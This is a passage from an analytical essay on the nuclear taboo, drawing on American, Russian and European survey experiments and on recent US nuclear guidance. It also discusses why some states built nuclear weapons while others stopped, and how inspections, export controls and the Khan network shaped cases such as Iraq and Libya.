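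| Bombing offered instead of the invasion | Preferred it to the invasion | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% | Just over 59% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | Less than half | Just over 59% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% | At least 59% |

News reports of the study often led with the claim that 60% of Americans would kill two million Iranians. That figure measures approval, and it includes some people who would have preferred the invasion but were willing to back the president. Approval is still the right measure of whether a president needs to fear the public's reaction. Tannenwald thinks this fear held back Eisenhower and Nixon, and on this evidence a president today would have less to fear than they did.

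Of the two bombings that kill 100,000 people, the nuclear one had 11 percentage points less support, so some people objected to the weapon itself. But most respondents accepted killing that many civilians by either method, which suggests that the norm against killing civilians is at least as weak among the American public as the norm against nuclear use.

### Do the answers mean what they seem to mean?

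Some critics object that the story offered only two options. Sagan and Valentino tested this by adding a third, modelled on the terms that Japan's emperor received in 1945. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1% chose this deal and 40.3% still chose the nuclear strike. Any third option would take votes from the first two, which explains part of the fall from 56%. Still, nuclear use had majority support only when people were offered no peaceful way to end the war. It is disturbing that 40% preferred killing 100,000 civilians to a settlement that would have ended the war.

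The choice of enemy probably raised support too. In his War on the Rocks article, Christopher Preble cites a 2013 Gallup survey in which nine in ten Americans viewed Iran unfavourably, the worst rating of any country listed. Iran had also started the fictional war, and many respondents gave revenge as their reason. Preble doubts that Americans would support a nuclear attack as readily if the United States had struck first. Other experiments support his caution. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Allison, Herzog and Ko that found little support among Americans, Japanese or South Koreans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

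Wording also affects how much support people express. In experiments that Smetana and colleagues review, Carpenter and Montgomery reduced support for bombing the Iranian city by reminding people of the ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians, and Koch and Wells reduced support for nuclear use by vividly describing the aftermath of an explosion. People may hold the norm but not think of it until someone brings it up.

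Sagan and Valentino replied with an experiment published in 2025, in which people read arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they would in a real public debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages. The warning that American use would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons later moved people much more than legal and moral arguments did, and it kept its effect even after people had read the other side. Fear of precedent was also the main objection in 2013, so it is probably the most durable part of the public's reluctance. This fear is more a prudential reason than a moral one.

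Survey respondents know their answers will kill no one, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Sagan and Valentino say that a thought experiment cannot reproduce the urgency and emotion of 1945, so support in a real war would be higher. But a real war would also bring fear of retaliation and pictures of burned civilians, and Koch and Wells found that descriptions of the aftermath alone lower support. Drawing on an Italian national survey, Battistelli and Farruggia argue in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (2025) that standard polls record people's abstract, reasoned opinions, while scenarios provoke an emotional attitude. If so, a poll showing that most people oppose nuclear weapons and an experiment showing that most would use them can both be right. The emotional attitude seems the better guide to how people would react during a war.

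A real war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, as Just Security notes, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in it. That does not refute the experiment, which was about a choice between bombing a city and losing 20,000 soldiers.

### Opinion outside the United States and since the invasion of Ukraine

Russians appear more reluctant than Americans, although the questions were different. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco report in the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that 71% of Russians opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, and 64% opposed even a nuclear explosion meant only as a demonstration. People in a repressive state may hide their opinions from interviewers, but Russian officials and commentators had been talking up nuclear use, so those who were merely trying to sound loyal had little reason to oppose it.

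Several researchers have asked whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the nuclear threats that came with it, changed public opinion on using nuclear weapons. Smetana and Onderco ran a survey experiment on nuclear use against NATO, and registered their method in advance so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. They found Russian opinion stable, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. *Hawks in the making?*, by contrast, found that Europeans were more willing to use nuclear weapons after the invasion. It surveyed the same people in September 2020 and June 2022, so a difference between samples cannot explain the change.

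American researchers disagree about the nuclear taboo. According to a summary in the magazine Lawfare, Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University (2024) argues from survey research that the taboo is not real and that publics will support nuclear use in many circumstances. In the same summer, the Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) surveyed 1,500 Americans, half of them serving or former members of the armed forces. Charli Carpenter, who works on the project, told UMass Amherst that the first results challenged claims that the taboo was eroding, though her team had not finished the analysis. Both could be right, since Schwartz is describing how strong the norm is and Carpenter how it has changed.

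*Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026), presented at a conference in June, is the largest attempt to measure the change. It repeated experiments from before the invasion with 13,200 people and ran paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India, all of which have nuclear weapons. Repeating the same questions is the right way to measure erosion, because a single survey cannot show whether a weak norm was once stronger. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

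### The people who would decide

Leaders order nuclear strikes, not the public. In 2013 Press and colleagues suggested that elites might not think very differently from the public, but Smetana and colleagues report that later studies found significant gaps between elite and public views.

In a 2018 study in the journal International Security, Reid Pauly examined declassified records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. He found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Games test people better than surveys in some ways, because players have hours to think, must defend their choices to colleagues, and face an opposing team that reacts to what they do. But the stakes are imaginary, and these players belonged to the generation of officials whose caution we already know about from the archives. The games are therefore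 better evidence of why the United States held back in the 1960s than of what its present leaders would do.

The gap between officials and the public would be reassuring if officials ignored public opinion. Smetana and colleagues tested whether they do. Their participants were British members of parliament and British and American government employees who work on policy. Each played a national security adviser and read a fictional intelligence memorandum. In one scenario, Iran had attacked bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops from the adviser's country and 6,100 local civilians. The president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response to such an attack. The nuclear option had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage, while the conventional option had a moderate chance and would cause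 less damage.

The researchers also varied the result of an opinion poll in the memorandum. In the high-support version, 81% of the public favoured a nuclear response. Participants who read that version were significantly more willing to support nuclear use and more likely to think their leader would order it. The effect was weaker when North Korea, the enemy in the fictional scenario, had already used a nuclear weapon. In that scenario the poll result influenced the British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on the Americans or the parliamentarians.

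Tannenwald saw public opinion mainly as a restraint on leaders, but this result suggests that it can also push them towards nuclear use. The experiment's conditions favoured this effect, because the leader had already promised a nuclear response and the government was divided. The 81% approval figure was also invented for the experiment, and it is well above the approval that Sagan and Valentino found in their American sample. Still, the experiment rules out the objection that public surveys are irrelevant because the public does not make the decision.

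### Threats over Ukraine

When President Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences they have never seen". A few days later, he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argues that such threats weaken the belief that nuclear use is unthinkable, though they do not violate the taboo. She found the American response somewhat reassuring, because the United States did not raise its own alert level and it postponed a missile test that Russia might have found provocative. In 2017, by contrast, President Trump had answered North Korea's threats with a nuclear threat of his own.

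American officials were most worried in the autumn of 2022, when Ukraine was retaking territory and Putin said that his threats were not a bluff. In October President Biden compared the danger to the Cuban missile crisis and warned of "Armageddon". The journalist Bob Woodward reported in his 2024 book *War* that American intelligence had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukrainian forces trapped the Russian troops around Kherson. Those troops retreated across the Dnipro in November, so they were not trapped. As in Korea in 1953, luck may have helped prevent nuclear use.

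Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet Russia did not use its own after that retreat, or after Ukrainian troops invaded its Kursk region in August 2024. But the norm is only one possible reason. The United States had privately warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, China had publicly opposed nuclear use, and Ukrainian troops were probably too dispersed to make good nuclear targets.

Other governments' reactions are more informative about the norm, because states that saw nuclear threats as normal would have had no reason to condemn them. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". An article in World Politics Review is titled *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo*. But the G20 did not punish anyone, and in 2024 Putin changed Russia's nuclear doctrine to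 widen the conditions for nuclear use.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a project on how others react to such threats. UNIDIR's *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026) announced a presentation of the project's preliminary results at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The conference urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to the Associated Press. None of those states attended, so the appeal shows how the norm's supporters feel but is weak evidence about the governments the norm needs to restrain.

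### The end of New START and the new American guidance

New START, the last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that the two countries are not negotiating new limits. The expiry does not breach the norm against nuclear use, because the treaty restricted the number of deployed weapons, not their use. States also kept the norm through the 1950s and 1960s, when no treaty limited the two arsenals. But Woolf worries that informal norms must now provide restraint that treaties used to help provide.

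She proposes that the nuclear powers begin by reissuing past statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. This would be easy for them to do, but for the same reason it might not achieve much. In January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and seven weeks later Putin made his threat over Ukraine.

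A change in American plans could affect the norm more directly. In August 2026 officials described a forthcoming revision of the guidance on how the armed forces plan for nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the new guidance will stress limited strikes and tactical weapons, which are meant for a battlefield or a regional war. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options".

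Colby argues that in a regional war, for example with China, the United States would be defending an important interest but not its own survival. A threat of massive retaliation would then be hard to believe, as Eisenhower's was in the 1950s, whereas a limited strike would be in proportion to the interest. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said the aim was to "raise the threshold" at which an opponent would consider nuclear use in a region. Other officials point out that potential enemies are expanding their own regional nuclear forces.

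Critics reply that an option credible as retaliation could also be used to start a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association asks whether the United States will come to rely on threats of first use to defend its interests abroad. MacDonald argued more generally in 2022 that when states plan to use small nuclear weapons against conventional threats, nuclear weapons start to look like ordinary tools of war. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted that change in 1953. The survey experiments give this worry some support, since Americans became much more willing to choose the nuclear strike when it had a clear military advantage.

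The new guidance may also reduce the risk of an arms race. NBC News reported that it would put less weight on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear weapons before they land. Damage limitation encourages arms races because each side builds more weapons to be sure that enough survive. Members of Congress who want a larger arsenal object to the change, arguing that limited threats are credible only if the United States would also win at every higher level of escalation. If Colby and Correll prevail, the United States might build fewer long-range weapons but become readier to use short-range ones.

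Both sides are predicting how an enemy would react to weapons that nobody has used in this way, and no experiment or war game can settle that. The final guidance would fit the norm fairly well if limited strikes are reserved for responding to an enemy's nuclear use. Also planning them against a conventional attack would continue an old American policy, since the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but it would give that policy more emphasis and more suitable weapons.

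### What would count as erosion

A threat, a change in doctrine and a nuclear strike are different kinds of evidence about the norm. A threat does not show that the norm has weakened, because much of its power to frighten comes from people regarding nuclear use as extraordinary. Erosion would show in how others respond. If a leader threatened a neighbour with nuclear attack and governments outside the conflict treated it as ordinary bargaining, the norm would be weaker than it was in November 2022.

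In doctrine, the main sign of a weakening norm would be a change in what officials feel they have to justify. By 1991, anyone who proposed using nuclear weapons had to justify it. If planners instead had to explain why they chose a conventional weapon over a small nuclear one, the norm would have lost most of its force. Deploying tactical nuclear weapons to units near the front, or letting local commanders decide when to fire them, would also be a warning sign, because governments seldom take such steps merely to send a signal.

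A nuclear detonation against an enemy would violate the norm even if it killed few people, but whether the norm survived would depend on what happened next. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2018) compares the norm with the one against bombing cities and concludes that nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts believe. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both claimed to avoid bombing civilians. Within a year, each was bombing the other's cities and citing the enemy's raids as the reason.

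## Why have some states built nuclear weapons while most have not?

In the early 1960s few experts expected the number of nuclear-armed states to stay as low as nine. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said the bomb might spread "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so this was a warning as well as a prediction. He had been gloomier in a 1960 election debate, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). The other two forecasts below come from Asterisk.

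| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 nations with a "nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 | 5 had weapons |
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, early 1963 | Eight more states might have weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel | China and Israel did. India exploded a device in 1974 and South Africa built bombs in the 1980s. The other four never built any. |
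| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 in 1970, and 7 in 1975 if India's test counts |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more states had the potential and the incentive | Three have built weapons since: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea |

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts about which countries would build nuclear weapons. The forecasts were mostly too pessimistic, partly because early forecasters looked at technology rather than intent and assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Analysts were bad at judging which capable countries would build the bomb, but they were good at identifying the capable ones, and every country that eventually built it had been on somebody's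 list of suspects.

The forecasts may also have prompted efforts that kept them from coming true. In November 1962, Bundy (1962) recorded Kennedy's approval for talks with Moscow on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. After China's test in 1964, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, a panel appointed by President Johnson, advised that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. Rostow (1964), in a State Department memorandum titled *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, urged the government to address each country's particular reasons for wanting the bomb.

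### Security, domestic politics and status

Most officials and scholars used to think it was obvious that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet any other way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this the security model. It predicts that each new arsenal will threaten another country, which will then build its own unless it has a nuclear ally it trusts.

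Sagan described two other models. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians who would gain from a nuclear programme form a coalition and use foreign threats to justify what they already want. In the norms model, leaders decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on what they think a modern, respected state does. Sagan compared the bomb to the national airlines of small, poor countries, which leaders founded because modern states have airlines.

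He also warns that evidence for the security model is too easy to find. Leaders like to say they acted for the nation's safety, and a historian who works backwards from a decision to build can usually find a threat that "must" have caused it.

Israel nevertheless fits the security model well. Its Arab neighbours had larger armies, and it had no formal ally. In 1963 Kennedy warned that American support would be in jeopardy unless inspectors could visit the Dimona reactor, but his leverage was limited because the United States had given Israel no security guarantee that he could threaten to withdraw. Israel allowed restricted visits and had a weapon by 1967. The decision was not automatic, since some Israeli leaders would have preferred to spend the money on conventional forces. Status explains little, because a country seeking prestige would have shown off its weapon, and Israel has never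 openly tested one or admitted to having one.

Pakistan had allies but stopped trusting them. They gave no help in its wars with India in 1965 and 1971, according to an article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security. Pakistan's defeat in 1971, when it lost what is now Bangladesh, is a likelier trigger for its nuclear programme than India's 1974 nuclear test, which the article treats as the main motive. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's scientists at Multan to discuss building a bomb in January 1972, more than two years before the test. India's test probably made the work more urgent. Both events gave Pakistan a security motive. Cost did not deter Bhutto, who said Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary.

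India fits the security model less well than its neighbour. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. On the security model, India should then have rushed to build its own bomb or sought protection from a nuclear power, but it did neither consistently. Prime Minister Shastri thought a bomb too expensive, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have one in 18 months and 50 for under $21 million, a figure that excluded the cost of the reactors. Shastri agreed to a small research project, which Bhabha's successor stopped.

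India finally tested in May 1974, less than three years after it had beaten Pakistan. Sagan's best evidence for domestic motives is who took part in the decision. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi relied on a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and nobody asked the armed forces how the bomb would affect their war plans. Gandhi was also unpopular after a recession and riots, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test. This evidence makes a purely military explanation hard to believe, but it doesn't prove her motive. She never explained it, and leaders may keep a security decision secret even from their ministers.

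### A bomb built and then dismantled

South Africa began research on nuclear explosives in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and the prime minister approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974. Scientists said they had first wanted the explosives for mining. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which suggests that the air force had not been consulted. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had built six bombs because of Soviet expansion in the region, especially the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975, but the research and the approval to build devices both came before those troops arrived.

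It is harder to say why South Africa ended the programme. Sagan points out that de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. His government then destroyed the weapons and burned the design documents before admitting that the programme had existed. Sagan takes this as a strong sign that it feared leaving the bomb to a government led by the African National Congress. But by September 1989 South Africa had already signed the 1988 agreement on Namibia's independence, and a ceasefire in Angola had reduced the military threat. Security and domestic politics both gave the government reasons to disarm, so the timing does not show which one explains the decision. South Africa had no security guarantee from a more powerful ally to replace the weapons. The NPT made disarmament more useful to a government trying to end its isolation, but South Africa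 joined only in 1991, after it had decided to disarm.

Status explains France's decision better than security does. In the 1950s France faced a Soviet threat and doubted American promises of protection, but so did West Germany, Italy and other European states that could have built the bomb and did not. Sagan argues that France differed because its leaders wanted it to remain a great power after losing its empire.

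Farago (2025) replies in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security considerations shape both. This is a fair description of Israel and Pakistan. But if every domestic dispute is ultimately treated as a security matter, no evidence could refute the security model. India's ten-year delay and South Africa's nuclear explosives for mining should count as evidence against it.

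### Four states that stopped

Sweden belonged to no military alliance, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were split, with the party's women's federation strongly opposed, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off a decision. Officially, scientists could study only how to protect the country from nuclear attack, though their work went further. By the 1960s many officers had realised that the bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and then ended what remained of the programme.

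Sweden decided against building nuclear weapons even though the Soviet threat remained, so a simple security explanation fails. American officials privately expected to help Sweden in a war, which may have made abstaining easier, but Sweden had no treaty that Washington could threaten to cancel. Domestic opposition and cost explain the decision better. The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons helped the opponents. According to the historian Thomas Jonter, Swedish politicians found a bomb harder to justify as their country became a leading advocate of disarmament. The NPT came too late to cause the decision.

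American protection and threats were the main reasons South Korea did not build nuclear weapons. President Park Chung-hee started a secret programme in the early 1970s, as the United States withdrew a division of troops. He tried to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States warned that the whole security relationship was at risk, and put pressure on the suppliers and on loans for South Korea's civilian reactors. Park gave up the French plant in early 1976.

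Park Chung-hee's interest in the bomb revived when President Carter planned to withdraw more troops from South Korea. He wanted the bomb more when American protection looked weaker, which is good evidence that the American security guarantee mattered. Domestic opposition had little influence under his dictatorship. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had little effect, since South Korea ratified it in April 1975 while still trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

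Pressure can stop a nuclear weapons programme even when a security guarantee is ending, as it did in Taiwan. Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's 1964 test and continued after joining the NPT in 1970. The United States forced it to stop sensitive work in the 1970s, then ended their defence treaty in 1980. Taiwan resumed the programme, as the security model predicts. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States, and American officials made Taiwan close the programme down. Taiwan still needed American weapons and reactor fuel, so defying the United States would have done it great harm. Washington had little help from public opponents of the programme, because the work was secret.

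Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and had given them all up by June 1996. Some prominent realists, scholars who explain state behaviour by power and security, had urged it to keep them as protection against Russia. Public support for keeping them rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993. Sagan argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's norm against acquiring nuclear weapons was decisive. In July 1990, while still seeking independence, Ukraine's parliament had voted 355 to 4 for a declaration that included a promise not to have nuclear weapons. Afterwards, even many hawks asked only to keep them temporarily. New nuclear states were also now associated more with North Korea or Iraq than with France, so the weapons offered little prestige.

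But Ukraine's choice was easier than it sounds, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine lacked the money to take control of the weapons and maintain them. The United States also offered aid and threatened economic isolation. In return for disarming, Ukraine received assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders, but no promise to defend it. Sagan argues persuasively that Western governments could coordinate the economic pressure more easily because the NPT had made a new nuclear state unacceptable. The norm probably worked mainly through that pressure. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 and again in 2022, which has made a similar bargain less attractive to any state considering one now.

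### What the statistics add

A few well-known cases may not be typical, so political scientists have also compared all states over many years. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) studied 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and distinguished between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. States in frequent military disputes or long rivalries were more likely to go further, while states with a great-power ally were less likely to do so. Growing wealth made proliferation more likely in poor countries but less likely in rich ones.

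Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), using data from 1939 to 1992, found that starting a nuclear weapons programme and acquiring the weapons have partly different causes. Security concerns mattered for both. Technology helped to explain which states started a programme, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which states acquired weapons. Earlier results on security guarantees had been mixed, so Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) tested their effect with updated data and found that they reduced proliferation.

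The kind of leader a state has also matters. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that dictators who hold power personally, and leaders who were once rebels, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Fewer people at home can stop such leaders.

These studies include thousands of yearly observations but only ten states that built weapons, so each state is a tenth of the evidence on acquisition. Researchers also disagree about dates. Some say India acquired the bomb in 1974, when it tested a device, and others say the late 1980s, when it had weapons it could deliver. Precise estimates are therefore not very reliable, but the broad findings on threats are fairly trustworthy because they recur across studies and fit the case histories.

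The NPT's effect is the hardest to measure. Jo and Gartzke found that members were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, but states that do not want nuclear weapons are also the most likely to join. Sweden and South Africa, for example, both joined after deciding against having them. Suppose that 100 states are able to build nuclear weapons. The 80 with no interest in them all join the treaty, the other 20 stay out, and ten of those 20 build them. Half of the non-members and none of the members would then have nuclear weapons, even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind.

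Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by using countries' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty has an effect of its own, but it isn't conclusive, because a government that likes treaties in general may still have private plans about nuclear weapons. Joining can also matter after a government has decided not to build them, because it reassures neighbours who might otherwise build their own and creates a group of officials and inspectors with an interest in keeping the promise.

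### Was it the norm or the alliances?

Six states built nuclear weapons in the 22 years to 1967, and only four have done so in the 59 years since, although many more countries are now able to. Supporters of the norm can cite this slowdown, which roughly coincides with the NPT, and the states that abstained without a nuclear ally. But restraint without an alliance is not always evidence for the norm. Argentina lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, yet it ended its nuclear competition with Brazil within a decade. Neither country had joined the NPT by then, and Sagan credits new civilian governments that wanted access to world markets.

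McNamara's list supports the view that alliances discourage countries from building the bomb. Of the four countries on it that never built one, three (Australia, Japan and West Germany) were American allies. None of the four that built one had a nuclear ally it could rely on. China had been allied with the Soviet Union, but the two had fallen out. The United States had selfish reasons to protect its allies. One that officials did not advertise, according to Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?*, was that more nuclear powers would make events harder for Washington to control.

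Alliances cannot fully explain which states built nuclear weapons, because Britain and France built them as NATO members and Sweden, outside NATO, did not. Alliances probably did the most to restrain the rich, capable states that forecasters worried about. The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons seems to have mattered more in countries where opinion was already divided, and in persuading governments to apply pressure together. The norm alone has seldom stopped a determined leader.

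Reassuring allies can also conflict with discouraging states from acquiring nuclear weapons. To reassure its allies, the United States keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first. Sagan notes that this policy implies that making nuclear threats is part of being a great power, which weakens the case against acquiring the weapons.

### South Korea, Japan and Europe

If alliances are a large part of why most states have not built nuclear weapons, then doubts about those alliances are dangerous. In 2020 Brewer and colleagues warned that American allies were losing confidence in the United States and that arms control was failing. Arms control has continued to fail in 2026, with the end of New START and another failed NPT review conference.

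South Korea has the most open debate about building nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that his country might build its own if North Korea's threat grew. Three months later the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, found that about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. In a 2024 survey of experts and officials by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, only about a third were in favour.

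Japan's taboo is stronger, but politicians have begun to question parts of its policy. Since 1967 its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to say whether a new security strategy would keep those principles. The debate was mainly about the ban on letting American weapons in, and relaxing it would strengthen Japan's alliance with the United States rather than replace it.

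In Europe, too, most of the discussion is about finding another protector. In March 2025 President Macron offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to other European countries, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland should look at its options related to nuclear weapons. That July Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. But Poles may now ask whether a French president would risk Paris to defend Warsaw, just as de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk American cities to defend France.

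Farago cautions the United States against relying on norms or democracy alone to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats. South Korea's history supports him, but the American pressure that worked there in the 1970s may no longer work. Park backed down because he feared losing American protection, and a government that expects to lose it anyway has less reason to back down. Brewer and colleagues add that the United States may hesitate to punish an ally it needs against China.

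## What happens when a state is caught seeking nuclear weapons?

The United States could stop the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programs because both governments depended on its protection or its exports. It had no such leverage over Iraq, Libya, North Korea or Iran, all of which joined the NPT and then hid nuclear work from inspectors. In each case, other governments had to detect the breach, agree that it was a breach, and decide how to respond.

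### What inspectors can catch

IAEA inspectors weigh and sample a state's declared nuclear material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They are checking whether enough material is missing to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the agency sets that threshold at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Inspectors have to notice a loss before the state can turn the material into a weapon, so IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

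This system is good at detecting theft from declared stores but poor at detecting undeclared ones. It also does not stop a state from legally getting close to a bomb. The NPT does not forbid enriching uranium, so a state can build up most of what it needs under inspection and then leave the treaty with three months' notice.

If the inspectors cannot account for something, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-member board. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure, and these are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

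### Iraq's hidden programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards and had not yet started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack made Iraq pursue a bomb more seriously. She says Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision or much money. After the attack, Saddam Hussein approved a secret programme to enrich uranium instead, with many more staff and no French technicians to see what they were doing. Defenders of the strike take Iraq's failure to get a bomb as proof that it worked.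 The strike may have gained time, since nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

The inspectors did not notice the new programme. They visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about twice a year and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a rushed plan to make one bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel before inspectors noticed it was missing, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan in January 1991.

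Bombing alone would have missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the war began. Inspectors later found more than twenty, because the Security Council had made access to any site a condition of the ceasefire. In September 1991 Iraqi guards surrounded one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about the programme. The inspectors dismantled what they found, and Iraq never restarted the programme.

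The IAEA changed its rules because of Iraq. Since 1992 it has asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, which can contain traces of unreported work. But the protocol is voluntary, and a government hiding nuclear work has good reason to refuse it.

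### The Khan network and Libya

Export controls are meant to stop a programme before inspectors have anything to find. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on lists of equipment they would sell only under safeguards. In 1992 they added dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military purposes.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, got around these controls. He had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and in the 1970s he took home the company's designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He first bought parts for Pakistan's own bomb. Later he and a group of middlemen sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered components from workshops in countries with weak controls, including a factory in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Controls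 on governments and large companies did little to stop a private business that could split an order among firms that did not know what they were making.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and his government pardoned him the next day. That April the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against this kind of trade.

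Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq that March, which had shown Muammar Gaddafi what might happen to him. But he had been trying to escape sanctions for years. The UN had imposed them in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and Libyan officials had offered to discuss weapons with the United States as early as 1999. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2006), credit threats combined with a believable promise that sanctions would end if Libya complied. Gaddafi was also giving up something he could not easily use, because the programme was going badly and many of the centrifuge parts Libya had bought were still in their crates.

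In 2011 NATO bombed Libya in support of a rebellion, and rebels killed Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

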